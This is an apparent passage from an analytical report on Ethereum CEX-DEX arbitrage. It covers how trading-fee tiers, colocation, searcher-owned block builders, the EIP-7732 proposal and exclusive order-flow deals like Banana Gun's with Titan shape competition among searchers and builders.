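On fees alone, a small Binance.US customer does almost as well as one of Binance's largest customers. This assumes that both can sell about 20 ETH at the quoted price. On an exchange with fewer orders, the sale itself may push the price down by more than the low fee saves.

A profit of $61 also overstates what a searcher with an ordinary account would earn, because it has to outbid rivals to trade first in the pool. It would lose money if it paid the builder more than $61, while a VIP 9 rival could pay $62 and still keep $31. If the rival gave up 79% of its revenue, as Wintermute did on its median trade, it would bid about $74. The searcher with the ordinary account would win only when better-placed searchers missed the opportunity or bid too little.

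The same arithmetic for the 19 searchers in Wu and colleagues' data shows how much the whole business depends on low trading fees. Together they traded $241.7 billion. Paying 0.10% instead of 0.01725% on that volume would have added $200 million in fees, against estimated revenue of $233.8 million. Kayle's extra fees, about $34 million, would have exceeded its revenue. In practice, the searchers would have skipped the trades that the higher fee made unprofitable, so they would have lost those trades rather than paid the extra $200 million.

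Fees matter far less to searchers in obscure tokens. One searcher, which Wu and colleagues label Poppy, traded only $35.5 million in 19 months but earned $372,000 in revenue, about 1% of that volume. Even the full ordinary fee would have cost it less than $30,000 more. A searcher with an ordinary account can therefore still do some CEX-DEX arbitrage, but is shut out of most trades in ETH and other major tokens, where the leading searchers typically earn less than 0.1% of the amount traded.

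### Qualifying for lower fees

Binance sorts its larger customers into VIP levels 1 to 9. In the 2024 schedule, VIP 9 requires $4 billion of trading in 30 days and a holding of 5,500 BNB. VIP 1 and 2 lower the fee for makers, who post an order and wait for someone to accept it, but leave the taker fee at 0.10%. A searcher that sells immediately pays the taker fee, so it gets its first discount at VIP 3, which requires $20 million of trading in 30 days.

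Few searchers could reach the top level through this arbitrage alone. Wintermute's on-chain trades averaged about $3.9 billion per 30 days, just under the VIP 9 threshold, and Kayle's about $2.1 billion. Lucian, with about $200 million, would have reached VIP 5. A firm that also trades on Binance for other reasons, as a large market maker does, gets a better rate than one that only hedges there. But the last few levels make little difference. Lucian would have paid about $230,000 more at the VIP 5 rate than at the VIP 9 rate, against revenue of $10.9 million. Wu and colleagues' assumption that everyone pays the lowest fee therefore distorts their estimates less than one might expect.

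The middle VIP levels became easier to reach during 2026. In March, Binance (2026) cut the BNB holding required for VIP 3 from 250 to 100. In July, Binance (2026) lowered the threshold for qualifying for VIP 3 through assets held instead of trading volume from $3 million to $1 million, and left trading fees unchanged. A new searcher with $1 million on the exchange can now get a taker fee of 0.06%, or 0.045% if it pays fees in BNB, before making any trades. On 26 November, Binance (2026) launched VIP Status Match, which lets high-volume individuals and institutions carry over their status from other platforms.

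Customers who reach Binance through an intermediary might not get these discounts. Accounts in its Exchange Link programme, including sub-accounts, stay at VIP 0 and pay fees of 0.10%. Only the master account can withdraw funds.

These thresholds fit paid access better than negotiated access, since Binance publishes them and upgrades customers automatically. They also favor searchers that already trade at high volume, because only those searchers get the low fee needed to win trades in the busiest pairs.

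### Market-maker programmes

Exchanges want orders waiting in their books, so they pay some customers to place them. Under the terms Binance (2024) announced for its spot programme, a customer pays no maker fee once its orders account for 0.05% of Binance's weekly maker volume, or $25 million. At 1%, Binance pays the customer a rebate of 0.008% of each trade. Binance automatically enrols customers who meet the threshold. Others can apply for a four-week trial if they show trading volume of more than $20 million. Binance removes anyone who misses the targets for three weeks in a row.

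The rebate doesn't lower the cost of an immediate sale. In the 2022 version of the programme, participants still paid the standard taker fee for their VIP level (Binance, 2022). Bybit also lowers the taker fee for its top tier of market makers, to 0.015%, slightly below Binance's best rate (Bybit, *Introduction to the Market Maker Incentive Program*). Customers must apply for each upgrade, so this discount is closer to negotiated access.

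A searcher could also hedge with a waiting order and collect a 0.008% rebate instead of paying a fee, which lowers the smallest gap worth trading to about 0.042%. But the price of ETH may drop before the order fills, leaving the searcher with the same unhedged position as if it had been slow to sell. The rebate is therefore more useful to a firm that already keeps orders on both sides of the market all day and can fit the ETH from the pool into that business.

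Binance has acknowledged that such programmes favour large firms. The Block reports that the exchange set up a separate programme for less-traded tokens, with rebates of up to 0.01%, arguing that smaller market makers can't meet requirements that cover every pair.

### Borrowing from the exchange

Credit lets a searcher keep less of its own money on the exchange. Since May, Binance (2026) has offered institutional loans of $1 million to $10 million to customers at any VIP level who have passed its company checks. Previously, only customers at VIP 5 or above were eligible. An individual can reach a VIP level and get its lower fees, but can't get this loan without a verified company.

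The customer borrows USDC or USDT for margin and futures trading, using the assets in up to ten sub-accounts as collateral. Binance allows leverage of up to five times, so a firm with $250,000 of its own could borrow $1 million and hold assets worth $1.25 million. The loan would then equal 80% of the assets' value. Binance asks for more collateral when that figure reaches 85%, and starts selling the customer's assets at 90%. If the firm held only ETH, Binance would ask for more collateral after a price fall of about 6% and start selling after a fall of about 11%.

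CEX-DEX searchers try not to bet on the price of ETH, but they hold the two sides of each hedge in different places. Suppose a searcher holds ETH in its wallet and has sold ETH futures on Binance to offset it. If the price rises, the wallet gains what the futures lose. But Binance doesn't count the wallet as collateral, so it may close the futures before the searcher's funds reach the exchange. Borrowing reduces the capital that the trade ties up, but the searcher still needs a reserve it can send quickly.

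Large firms can also borrow from a prime broker, a company that lends to professional traders and gives them access to several exchanges through one relationship. The broker takes the risk that the client won't repay, so it runs its own checks on the client's identity and finances.

### Where the servers are

An exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, runs in a particular data centre. Traders can place their own machines in the same data centre, which is called colocation, or rent a server nearby. Kraken, whose engines are in an Equinix data centre in London, publishes what each kind of connection offers and requires.

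| Connection to Kraken | Typical round trip | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Cable to Kraken's own equipment | 0.2 milliseconds | VIP status, a confidentiality agreement and machines at Equinix London |
| Server rented from Beeks, a hosting company, on the same campus | 0.2 milliseconds | A subscription, and arrangements with a Kraken account manager |
| Amazon's cloud (AWS) in London | 2 milliseconds | An approved internet address, or a private link for VIP customers |
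| Private line from the US | 60 milliseconds | A subscription with a network provider |
| Private line from Tokyo | 140 milliseconds | A subscription with a network provider |

At Kraken, a customer can buy nearly all the speed that VIP status brings, because the rented Beeks server is about as fast as the direct cable. Planned trading volume can also count towards that status. *Kraken Steps Up Speed Race with New Equinix Colocation Service* (Kirui, 2026) reported that individuals as well as institutions could use the direct service when it launched in April. Other exchanges are stricter. According to its *Colocation Services*, WhiteBIT requires company verification and a signed agreement for access.

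Many exchanges run in a public cloud, where anyone can rent a machine in the same region. Glassnode, a data company that measures connection times to exchanges, finds that Binance's order systems are in AWS's Tokyo region. From a server there, a simple message takes about 0.7 milliseconds to make the round trip to an exchange. Some exchanges state their exact location. BitMEX moved from Dublin to Tokyo in August 2025, and its *Important Announcement* named the AWS zone that would hold its matching engine and suggested that customers might want to relocate.

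A trader who rents a server in the right city may still not qualify for an exchange's fastest connections. According to Glassnode, only VIP customers can send Binance spot orders through its fastest interface, which uses a financial messaging standard called FIX. Other customers use a slower interface. Binance (2022) limited its low-latency futures service to high-frequency traders who had qualified for one of its liquidity programmes. Frequent traders also need higher request limits, which Binance gives to customers who reach VIP status through their trading volume.

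The exchange can also control who gets closest to its matching engine inside the cloud. AWS lets a customer place machines physically close together in a "cluster placement group". Coinbase runs its matching engine in one, according to a company postmortem quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Reliability fail*. The owner of a group can share it with another AWS customer. AWS tested this with the exchange One Trading by sending orders and cancellations over four kinds of connection for 24 hours. At high message rates, the slowest 1% of round trips were 41% faster from inside the shared group than over a private link from elsewhere in the same zone, and 98% faster than over the internet. A trader can rent a machine from Amazon, but only the exchange can give the trader a place in its group. AWS describes the shared group as suited to One Trading's largest market makers.

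Differences of a fraction of a millisecond probably matter less in CEX-DEX arbitrage on Ethereum than in trading between centralized exchanges. A searcher in Tokyo can learn of a new Binance price in about a millisecond, but its bid may then take about 100 milliseconds to reach a builder on another continent. A server in the wrong city is a more serious handicap, because a searcher whose prices are a tenth of a second old bids on worse information just before the block closes. Fractions of a millisecond could matter again when the searcher hedges, because everyone who follows the pool learns of the trade at about the same time, and in a thinly traded token the first few sales can use up the good prices.

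## Trading firms that run their own block builder

A searcher with an exchange account and a server in the right city can work out what a trade is worth, but still needs a builder to put it in a block. The two largest CEX-DEX searchers in Wu and colleagues' data, SCP and Wintermute, shared owners with the builders beaverbuild and rsync, respectively. Economists call this vertical integration. Beaverbuild made about 39% of Ethereum's blocks from August 2023 to March 2025 and rsync about 13%, based on Wu and colleagues' block counts.

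### What the searcher gains

One advantage of running a builder is having more time to decide on a trade. An outside searcher has to send its trade across the network early enough for the builder to add it to the block. A searcher that works inside the builder skips that step and can change its trade or its payment until almost the last moment. Wu and colleagues note that some integrated searchers can act closer to the actual block time for this reason.

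In the earlier pool example, a Binance price of $2,010 makes the arbitrage worth $93, and a searcher offers the builder $74. If ETH falls by $1 just before the block closes, the 21.55 ETH brings in about $22 less. An outside searcher that can no longer withdraw its offer loses about $2, while an in-house searcher can still lower its payment or drop the trade. If ETH rises by $1, the trade is worth about $116, and the in-house searcher can bid based on that higher value against rivals whose offers reflect the older price.

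Inclusion is also more certain when a firm owns the builder, because an outside builder might receive the trade too late or prefer a competitor's. But the builder must still win the auction for the block, and rsync lost most auctions. Wintermute therefore also sent trades to other builders, whose blocks account for about $9.5 million of its estimated $24.3 million profit.

Owning a builder also protects a firm's trading strategy. Builders read the bundles they receive in plain text, so an outside builder learns which pools a searcher trades in, how much it buys and what it will pay. A dishonest builder could copy the trade or pass the information to its own searcher. Fear of losing business discourages this, but the searcher has no technical protection. A firm with its own builder avoids this risk on trades it sends only to that builder.

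Finally, a trading firm that runs its own builder saves money because its payments to that builder stay with the same owner. The owner loses only what the builder has to pass on to the proposer, which depends on what rival builders can bid.

### What the builder gains in the auction

Suppose builders A and B have each received ordinary transactions worth $200 in fees. The searcher with the $93 trade offers $74 for inclusion. A weaker searcher offers $60 for the same trade and sends it to both builders. The table shows what happens if the stronger searcher is independent and if it belongs to A's owner.

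| | Searcher sends to both builders | Searcher belongs to A's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Fees in A's block | $274 | $274 |
| Fees in B's block | $274 | $260 |
| Winning bid to the proposer | About $274 | Just over $260 |
| Searcher keeps | $19 | $19 |
| Winning builder keeps | Almost nothing | About $14 |

When both builders have the trade, they outbid each other until the proposer gets nearly all the fees. But if only A has it, A can stop bidding once it passes $260, and its owner makes $33 in total.

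An independent searcher could also keep $33 if it knew that $60 was the offer to beat. Because it doesn't know, it offers more to be safe, and the excess goes to the proposer. A's owner avoids this problem because MEV-Boost is an open auction with rising bids. Relays publish the bids as they arrive, so the builder can see roughly how much it needs to pay.

*Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market*, by Yang, Nayak and Zhang, estimates how much such gaps cost proposers, using the full bids from 301,479 auctions held between April and December 2023. It compares the value of the best block in each auction with that of the second-best, which is the most that ordinary competition would force the winner to pay. Proposers lost between 5.6% and 11.5% because some builders had more valuable transactions than others, and only 0.5% to 1.7% because builders bid less than competition should have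 forced them to. The larger loss comes from every kind of private flow, including flow from separate companies. The estimate also uses payments that reach the builder's known accounts, so in the example it would count the $14 that A keeps and miss the $19 that stays with its searcher.

An in-house searcher can also make up for a shortage of other transactions. If A's owner puts the whole $93 towards winning, A can beat B's $260 as long as its ordinary transactions bring in more than $167, which is $33 less than the $200 that B's bring in.

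That allowance grows quickly when prices are volatile. At a Binance price of $2,020, the same pool offers a profit of $433. If the weaker searcher's offer rises in proportion, to $279, B's block is worth $479. A could beat it with $46 of ordinary fees, less than a quarter of B's.

Real auctions follow this pattern. Heimbach and colleagues found that builders with their own CEX-DEX searchers were more likely to win when prices were volatile. Yang and colleagues found that the differences between builders widened as the MEV in a block increased. CEX-DEX trades often fill less than 2% of a block's space but supply more than 15% of its value, so a single trading firm can decide which builder wins.

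### Two pairs of accounts

Wu and colleagues found that SCP and Wintermute each passed nearly 90% of the revenue from a typical arbitrage trade to their own builder when it built the block. Across all builders, SCP gave up about 81% of its total revenue and Wintermute about 66%. Both also sent their more lucrative trades to their own builders. Searchers that spread their trades evenly among builders mostly had median margins of 30% to 70%.

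Taken alone, SCP's accounts show that it earned only slightly more than Shen, an independent searcher, on about five times the volume. But much of what SCP paid out went to its own builder, and some of that money never reached a proposer.

The searcher's internal payment to the builder determines how they divide the profit, but it doesn't change the owner's total. In the auction example, the owner makes $33 whatever the payment. A payment of $74 leaves the searcher with $19 and the builder with $14, while a payment of $90 would leave them with $3 and $30. With a payment of $50, the searcher would show a profit of $43 and the builder a loss of $10.

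Wu and colleagues therefore combined each builder's accounts with its searcher's. They subtracted the builder's bids and any refunds to users from its fees, then added the searcher's estimated profit in the same blocks.

| | Blocks | Builder's profit | Searcher's profit in those blocks | Combined profit | Average combined margin per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beaverbuild and SCP | 1,603,780 | $66.68 million | $11.05 million | $77.73 million | 7.92% |
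| rsync and Wintermute | 543,564 | $9.65 million | $14.77 million | $24.42 million | 27.06% |
| Titan (owns no known searcher) | 1,206,806 | $92.44 million | – | $92.44 million | 5.85% |

The first pair made 86% of its combined profit through its builder, and the second made 60% through its searcher. Counting only its builder accounts, rsync made $9.65 million in total but had an average margin of −2.24% per block, which can happen because the average gives small and large blocks equal weight. When Wintermute's profit is included, rsync's blocks were by far the most profitable of the three builders' blocks. It also paid proposers the most per block, about $288 compared with $251 for beaverbuild and $221 for Titan. Wu and colleagues conclude that rsync competed selectively for valuable blocks and made its money mainly as a searcher.

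The combined figures are upper bounds, because the searcher portion uses the same generous hedging assumptions as the $233.8 million total. They also don't deduct salaries, server costs or private rebates. Titan, for example, may have returned part of its $92.44 million to the outside firms that supplied its best transactions. But the table also omits what the searchers earned in other builders' blocks, which would bring the first pair's total to about $80 million and the second's to about $34 million.

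The paper also tests a common explanation for why builders sometimes bid more than they collect, which is that the owner may still gain overall if the builder's searcher profits from the same block. Counting the searcher's profit reduced beaverbuild's loss-making blocks from 498,388 to 426,335, and rsync's from 179,925 to 153,713. About six in seven of the loss-making blocks still lost money, with an average loss of around $5 per block for beaverbuild and $25 for rsync.

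A builder might accept small losses because a high win rate makes it more useful to outside searchers and wallets, which may bring it better transactions later. Zhang and colleagues point to this motive and to payments that a builder might receive off-chain.

### Wintermute without rsync

Between February and April 2024, rsync's share fell from 25% to below 15% as it lost ground to builders with better access to outside transactions, while beaverbuild and Titan grew. Wintermute's median profit margin shrank steadily over the same months and was below 10% by June. Wu and colleagues interpret this as Wintermute defending rsync by handing over more of its revenue so that its builder could bid higher.

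By June it had little left to hand over. Order flow from another large searcher helped Titan expand again that summer, and by September rsync built fewer than 5% of blocks. Wintermute's margin then recovered quickly.

Wintermute's owner may not have been better off on each trade, despite the higher margin. Suppose a searcher pays its own builder $84 of the $93, about 90%. The searcher keeps $9 and, in the auction example, its builder keeps $24, so the owner earns $33. If the owner closes the builder and the searcher pays an outside builder $74, the searcher keeps $19. Its margin doubles from about 10% to 20%, but the owner's income falls from $33 to $19.

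That comparison holds only if the firm's builder wins. A builder with 5% of blocks wins one auction in twenty, and its owner still pays for engineers, servers and unprofitable bids. Wintermute could reasonably conclude those benefits no longer covered these costs, even though each block rsync won was lucrative.

Later events are better evidence that a searcher doesn't need its own builder. Wintermute was still the leading CEX-DEX searcher in early 2026, more than a year after rsync's retreat. It kept its other advantages and could buy block space from other builders. Similarly, the builder Titan earned more than either searcher-builder pair combined, without owning a searcher.

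Neither case shows that owning a builder is worthless. Unlike a new searcher, Wintermute had years to build up its trading business while rsync was a major builder, and its size may now get it good treatment from outside builders.

### The builder market in late 2026

In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024, Titan and beaverbuild together had 87.7%, according to Zhang and colleagues. In their study of searcher competition, Sarenche and Liu report that Titan alone made about half of all blocks in May 2026.

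By December 2025, BuilderNet had taken over beaverbuild's share. Flashbots, which develops MEV software, launched the network in November 2024 with beaverbuild and the software company Nethermind. Its operators share the transactions they receive and run the same block-building program inside secure hardware designed to keep them from reading those transactions. An operator that also owns a searcher should therefore have no private view of its competitors' trades. Flashbots has an interest in how people see this market, and it employs Danning Sui, who wrote the CEX-DEX profit estimates with three co-authors.

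SCP's share of CEX-DEX payments fell sharply after BuilderNet replaced beaverbuild, which suggests that SCP depended on its builder more than Wintermute did. But SCP may also have chosen to trade less, or moved some of its business to addresses that researchers haven't linked to it.

BuilderNet has done little to increase competition so far. Zhang and colleagues describe the concentration among builders as entrenched, and CEX-DEX arbitrage still has only two leaders. Wintermute's new rival has not been identified, so outsiders cannot rule out that it is affiliated with a builder.

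### What Glamsterdam changes

Developers call Glamsterdam's plan to sell blocks within Ethereum's own protocol enshrined proposer-builder separation. Its specification is EIP-7732.

A builder would first deposit a stake of at least 1 ETH, compared with 32 ETH for a validator, according to the specification on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site. Builders would have their own registry and would not have to wait in the validator queues. For each block, a registered builder signs a bid committing it to specific contents and a payment. The proposer chooses a bid and publishes it, and the builder then releases the contents. A committee of validators reports whether the contents arrived on time. The protocol takes the payment from the builder's stake, so the proposer no longer needs a relay to guarantee it.

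To register, a builder needs a key and a deposit but doesn't have to give a name, company or reference. A companion specification on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site covers the contracts for joining and leaving. It lets a builder withdraw through a separate address, so the key that signs its bids isn't the only one that can close its registration.

The upgrade isn't live yet. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026), developers opened a public test network in August and scheduled the upgrade of an older one, Sepolia, for 6 October. They planned to upgrade the Hoodi test network on 26 October but postponed this four days beforehand. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) gives the new date as 15 December.

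### Would open registration help new builders?

Anyone can already assemble a block and submit a bid under MEV-Boost, yet one company builds half the blocks. The obstacle for newcomers is getting transactions. In Pahari and Canidio's sample, most of the fees came from transactions that were each available to only one builder, and a place in a public registry would not give a newcomer any of them.

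Even the channels that serve several builders are selective. Yang and colleagues found that MEV-Share and MEV Blocker each set their own rules for which builders count as reputable, and send transactions to every builder that meets them. Leading builders usually qualify, but new ones have more trouble. They need a good record to receive these transactions, but they need the transactions to win blocks and build that record.

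Yang and colleagues argue that alternative designs for selling blocks can't solve this, because they may leave the same supply chain in place. They think a solution must protect transaction senders from dishonest builders and remove the incentive to favour a single builder. EIP-7732 does neither. In the auction example, A's owner would make the same $33 whether a relay or the protocol handled the bid.

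The upgrade's designers had a narrower aim. In the *EIP-7732* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one participant noted a debate over whether the change would simply move MEV-Boost's market structure into the protocol. The reply was that the "bug" is a trusted party that everyone has to use, and that the proposal fixes this with as few changes as possible.

EIP-7732 may not end the use of outside relays. *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem*, which recommends the proposal as the upgrade's main feature, acknowledges that researchers found no way to completely remove the incentive to use them. Trading firms that profit from last-second prices would have a reason to keep using a relay that offered faster delivery or a later deadline.

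Registration could also make it harder for new builders to enter. Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* objects that a compulsory stake has this effect in a market that is already highly centralized. One ETH is a small sum for a trading firm, but a builder that pays from its stake needs enough to cover its bids. The winning builder in the October 2023 block described earlier paid the proposer 10.32 ETH. Such large bids come when prices jump, which is also when a newcomer with a good arbitrage strategy would have its best chance against builders that have a larger number of ordinary transactions.

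Zhang and colleagues attribute the concentration to the separation of proposers and builders itself. They argue that a competitive market needs low barriers to entry, equal information and limits on the advantages of size, and that this one lacks all three. They also found that the market shares of Titan and beaverbuild once rose and fell with payments from exclusive order flow but later stopped doing so. The two builders no longer needed a steady supply of exclusive transactions to keep their position. If that is right, even a newcomer that obtained some private flow could struggle to catch up.

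The change could be more useful to a searcher that wants to build only occasional blocks. The searcher could register under a pseudonym, fill most of the block from the public mempool and add its own trade without showing it to another builder. The example builder needed only $46 of ordinary fees to win at a Binance price of $2,020, but at $2,010 it needed $167, which would be hard to collect from the public mempool alone. A searcher whose trades finished on-chain would not need an exchange account either.

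## Exclusive order-flow agreements between separate firms

Titan became the largest builder without owning a known searcher. Some of its most valuable transactions come from separate firms that send them only to Titan. The supplier may be a searcher, a wallet or a trading bot. People use trading bots such as Banana Gun and Maestro through the messaging app Telegram, often to buy a new token just after it launches. In return for exclusivity, the builder may pay the supplier a rebate, give its transactions priority or promise to protect them from copying.

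### Why send transactions to only one builder?

A supplier that deals with only one builder can gain in the same way as a trading firm that owns a builder, but the two companies have to divide the gain. Suppose builders A and B each hold ordinary transactions worth $200, and a trading bot sends transactions worth another $50 only to A. A can win with a bid just above $200, which leaves almost $50 for A and the bot to divide.

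The bot also takes a risk. If A's ordinary transactions bring in only $140, the extra $50 isn't enough to beat B, and the bot's users have to wait for a later block. Transactions that paid $5,000 would win the auction for A even then. Exclusivity therefore works best for a supplier whose transactions are valuable enough to decide the auction by themselves.

Most builders accept bundles from anyone, so a supplier can send its order flow to a single builder without asking permission. It needs the builder's agreement only to get something in return.

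### Banana Gun and Titan

*Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* examines an extreme case, Ethereum block 21,000,813, built in October 2024. Banana Gun's transactions brought Titan 55.5 ETH. Titan won the block with a bid of 2.8 ETH, and the next-highest bid was 0.028 ETH. A rival with the same transactions could have bid close to 55.5 ETH, so the low bids suggest no rival had them.

The proposer received about 5% of what Banana Gun's transactions paid. Titan and Banana Gun could share the other 52.7 ETH, and only they know how they divided it. Titan bid 100 times as much as the runner-up, possibly to guard against a higher bid in the last moments of the auction.

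Banana Gun usually sends its transactions to multiple builders. In October 2024, they appeared in more blocks from other builders than from Titan. Yang and colleagues suspect that Titan gets exclusive access only when the transactions are especially profitable, which fits the arithmetic above.

To find more such cases, they take a winning block and add the value of its public transactions to the value of one supplier's private transactions in it. If the sum is more than 1.15 times the second-highest bid, they infer that the supplier dealt only with the winner, since a rival with the same transactions could have bid more. The factor of 1.15 allows for builders that bid a little less than their blocks are worth. The method misses exclusive transactions too small to affect the auction, and it would fail if builders colluded.

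The test flagged 34,442 blocks from January to October 2024 in which Banana Gun had dealt only with Titan. Proposers lost an estimated 17,488 ETH in these blocks, about a third of their estimated losses that year. These losses averaged 0.5 ETH per block, so the 52.7 ETH was far from typical. Across all blocks, the median daily loss rose from 4.1% of block value before 2024 to 21.2% in 2024. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the 2024 losses to new arrangements between suppliers and builders under separate ownership.

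### What stops the builder from cheating

Builders can read the transactions they receive, so they could copy or sandwich them. A supplier's only defence is to stop sending transactions to a builder it no longer trusts.

That threat is serious when the supplier is large. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of Banana Gun's contracts paid builders 56,608 ETH over 92 weeks, or about 615 ETH a week. A builder caught stealing from a single block would risk its share of that income. But the threat works only if the supplier notices the abuse. A supplier can see from public data what a builder collected and bid, but not whether the builder first showed the supplier's transactions to a competitor.

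Competing suppliers tend to avoid the same builder, possibly because they fear leaks. Yang and colleagues found that Banana Gun sent exclusive transactions to beaverbuild in January 2024 and later moved to Titan. Its competitor Maestro had an exclusive arrangement with beaverbuild.

The terms of these deals are private, which makes suppliers' profits hard to estimate. Judging by on-chain data, jaredfromsubway.eth, a leading sandwich searcher, kept only 1.3% of its revenue as profit. It dealt exclusively with beaverbuild in 22,230 blocks in 2024. Its real profit may be higher if beaverbuild returned some of the money off-chain.

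Private channels that serve several builders also rely on reputation. Yang and colleagues collected their entry requirements in 2024:

- MEV Blocker required a builder to have at least 1% of the market in every week of the previous month.
- MEV-Share asked for a "competitive" market share.
- Merkle wanted a record of handling bundles honestly, or a conversation with its team.
- MeowRPC sent transactions to top builders that its team trusted.

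A new builder could buy the 1% share by bidding more than its blocks earned. Yang and colleagues replayed past auctions with a hypothetical new builder that had only public transactions, and estimated the smallest subsidy it would need for a month. The estimate was close to zero before May 2023 but more than 18 ETH by October 2024. The 1% share would only have qualified the builder for MEV Blocker, and the builder would still have had to persuade searchers and trading bots to trust it.

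These channels also depend on their own suppliers. Maestro used to send many of its transactions through MEV-Share and MEV Blocker. When it stopped in November 2023, both channels became much less important in deciding auctions.

### Kayle and Titan

The evidence for a deal between Titan and the searcher labelled Kayle is less direct. Wu and colleagues found that Kayle sent 52% of its CEX-DEX volume to Titan and 45% to beaverbuild. That split does not look exclusive, but Kayle paid Titan about twice as much as it paid all other builders combined, and nearly twice as much per dollar traded. Kayle's trades earned more revenue in Titan's blocks than in other builders' blocks, and Kayle kept a smaller share of it.

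Wu and colleagues then compared Kayle's trading volume in Titan's blocks, as a share of all CEX-DEX volume, with Titan's share of all blocks. They used daily figures from 1 June to 30 September 2024, when both firms were growing. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the days ranked in the same order on both measures.

Kayle's share on one day also had a correlation of 0.655 with Titan's share on the next, and the correlation faded over a week. Titan's share correlated about as strongly with Kayle's later volume. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which Kayle's payments let Titan bid more in later auctions, and Titan's wins put more of Kayle's trades on the chain.

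Part of the 0.74 would appear even without a deal, because Kayle's volume in Titan's blocks depends on how many blocks Titan wins. Suppose Kayle accounts for 20% of CEX-DEX volume and sends every trade to every builder. Kayle's trades in Titan's blocks would then make up about 6% of all CEX-DEX volume if Titan builds 30% of blocks, and about 8% if Titan builds 40%.

The correlations across days have a similar weakness, because two figures that both rise over a summer tend to correlate at a lag of one day in either direction, whatever the cause. Wu and colleagues also calculated the correlation within 30-day windows, and it was still significant. This reduces the problem of a shared trend but does not remove the overlap between the two measures.

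Kayle's higher payments and lower margins in Titan's blocks are better evidence of a deal than the data on losing blocks from December 2024 that Wu and colleagues also cite. In those data, Kayle's trades appeared only in blocks that Titan had submitted, but the data cover only eight minutes at one relay. According to Pahari and Canidio, who use the same data, beaverbuild sent that relay only 1,418 of the 21,447 blocks it submitted to major relays. Kayle could have sent the same trades to beaverbuild, and the blocks containing them could be missing from the sample.

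### The price of dealing with one builder

Wu and colleagues call a searcher exclusive if it sends more than half of its volume to one builder, and neutral otherwise. Most exclusive searchers had median profit margins of 20% to 40%, compared with 30% to 70% for neutral ones. Neutral searchers often made more than $10 on their median trade, while most exclusive searchers made less than $5. The exclusive group includes SCP and Wintermute, whose owners also ran builders. The table shows the other four exclusive searchers and, for comparison, two neutral ones.

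| Searcher | Main builder and its share of volume | Estimated revenue | Paid to builders | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayle | Titan, 52% | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | 27.9% |
| Thresh | beaverbuild, 60% | $3.2 million | $1.0 million | 59.7% |
| Senna | beaverbuild, 89% | $504,000 | $268,000 | 27.2% |
| Graves | Titan, 100% | $173,000 | $353,000 | −272.1% |
| Shen | Neutral | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | 53.2% |
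| Maokai | Neutral | $4.4 million | $1.1 million | 69.7% |

Kayle paid builders 57% of its revenue, while Shen paid 35%. At Shen's rate, Kayle would have kept about $6 million more, which is a rough estimate of what it may have paid for priority, unless Titan returned some of the money. A deal may not explain the whole gap, because the two searchers may also have faced different competition.

Comparing trades by the same searcher avoids that problem. Most exclusive searchers kept a smaller share of revenue in their main builder's blocks than in other blocks, which suggests that they paid extra for the relationship. But Thresh kept a slightly larger share in beaverbuild's blocks, so it may have sent most of its trades there simply because beaverbuild won so often.

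Graves appears to have paid Titan twice what it earned. A trading firm would have little reason to keep doing this unless it received money not counted in the estimates, such as a rebate or additional trading profit. Other exclusive searchers' margins could also be underestimated if they receive unseen rebates.

### A measure of exclusivity

A supplier that sends 60% of its payments to Titan may have a deal with Titan, or may be sending its transactions to everyone while Titan wins 60% of blocks. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare where a supplier's payments go with each builder's share of the market. They treat all transactions that call the same contract as one order flow. In each week they calculate

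D = Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / sᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the flow's payments that goes to builder i, and sᵢ is that builder's share of blocks. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the flow follows the market exactly. The flow's exclusivity score is

E = Σ over weeks of D × √R,

where R is the flow's total payment to builders that week. The square root gives large flows more weight without letting them dominate.

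Suppose builders A, B and C have 50%, 48% and 2% of the market, and three flows each pay 16 ETH a week, so √R is 4. The table below gives the scores, calculated with natural logarithms. The last column shows how long each flow would take to reach 108.03, the score above which Zhang and colleagues call a flow exclusive.

| Where the payments go | D | Weekly score | Weeks to reach 108.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
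| 50% to A, 48% to B, 2% to C | 0 | 0 | Never |
| All to A | 0.69 | 2.8 | 39 |
| All to C | 3.91 | 15.6 | 7 |

The measure quickly flags a flow that goes entirely to a small builder, because chance can hardly explain it, but takes much longer to identify a deal with a market leader. It can also flag a large public service that differs only slightly from the market, if the differences add up over many weeks. Uniswap's router, the contract through which many people trade on that exchange, scored 108.07 for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues removed it by hand.

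They chose the threshold by testing it on 175 contracts that earlier research or public labels had classified. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78 out of 1, so some flows are probably misclassified.

From September 2023 to August 2025, builders received 280,555 ETH from 75 exclusive flows, or 70.5% of all builder revenue from trading. Earlier studies had missed 68 of them. Nine were non-atomic strategies such as CEX-DEX arbitrage, and these nine accounted for 71% of all payments from non-atomic MEV.

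Not all of the 70.5% came from deals between separate firms. The main contracts of SCP and Wintermute account for 51,705 ETH, and without them the figure falls to about 58%. The total also includes everything a flagged contract paid, even to builders outside the deal. Banana Gun's contract, the largest of the 75, accounts for 14% of builders' trading revenue, although Banana Gun often dealt with several builders.

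### Exclusive transactions from shared suppliers

Pahari and Canidio measure exclusivity for each transaction separately. In their eight-minute sample, most of the fees from exclusive transactions came from senders that also used other builders. Senders that used two builders supplied 69% of these fees, and senders that gave exclusive transactions to a single builder supplied about 7%.

Pahari and Canidio got the 7% figure by treating all transactions that call the same contract as coming from one sender. When they grouped transactions by signing address instead, the figure rose to 49%. They prefer grouping by contract because a searcher often signs from many addresses. They probably also missed some of beaverbuild's exclusive suppliers, because the sample contains few beaverbuild blocks.

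A searcher can send each builder the same trade with a different amount or payment. Pahari and Canidio found groups of such transactions from the same sender, targeting the same pools. The highest payment to one builder was on average almost 70% above the highest payment to another. When they counted these near-duplicates as shared rather than exclusive, the percentage of all fees from exclusive transactions fell only from 84% to 77.2%.

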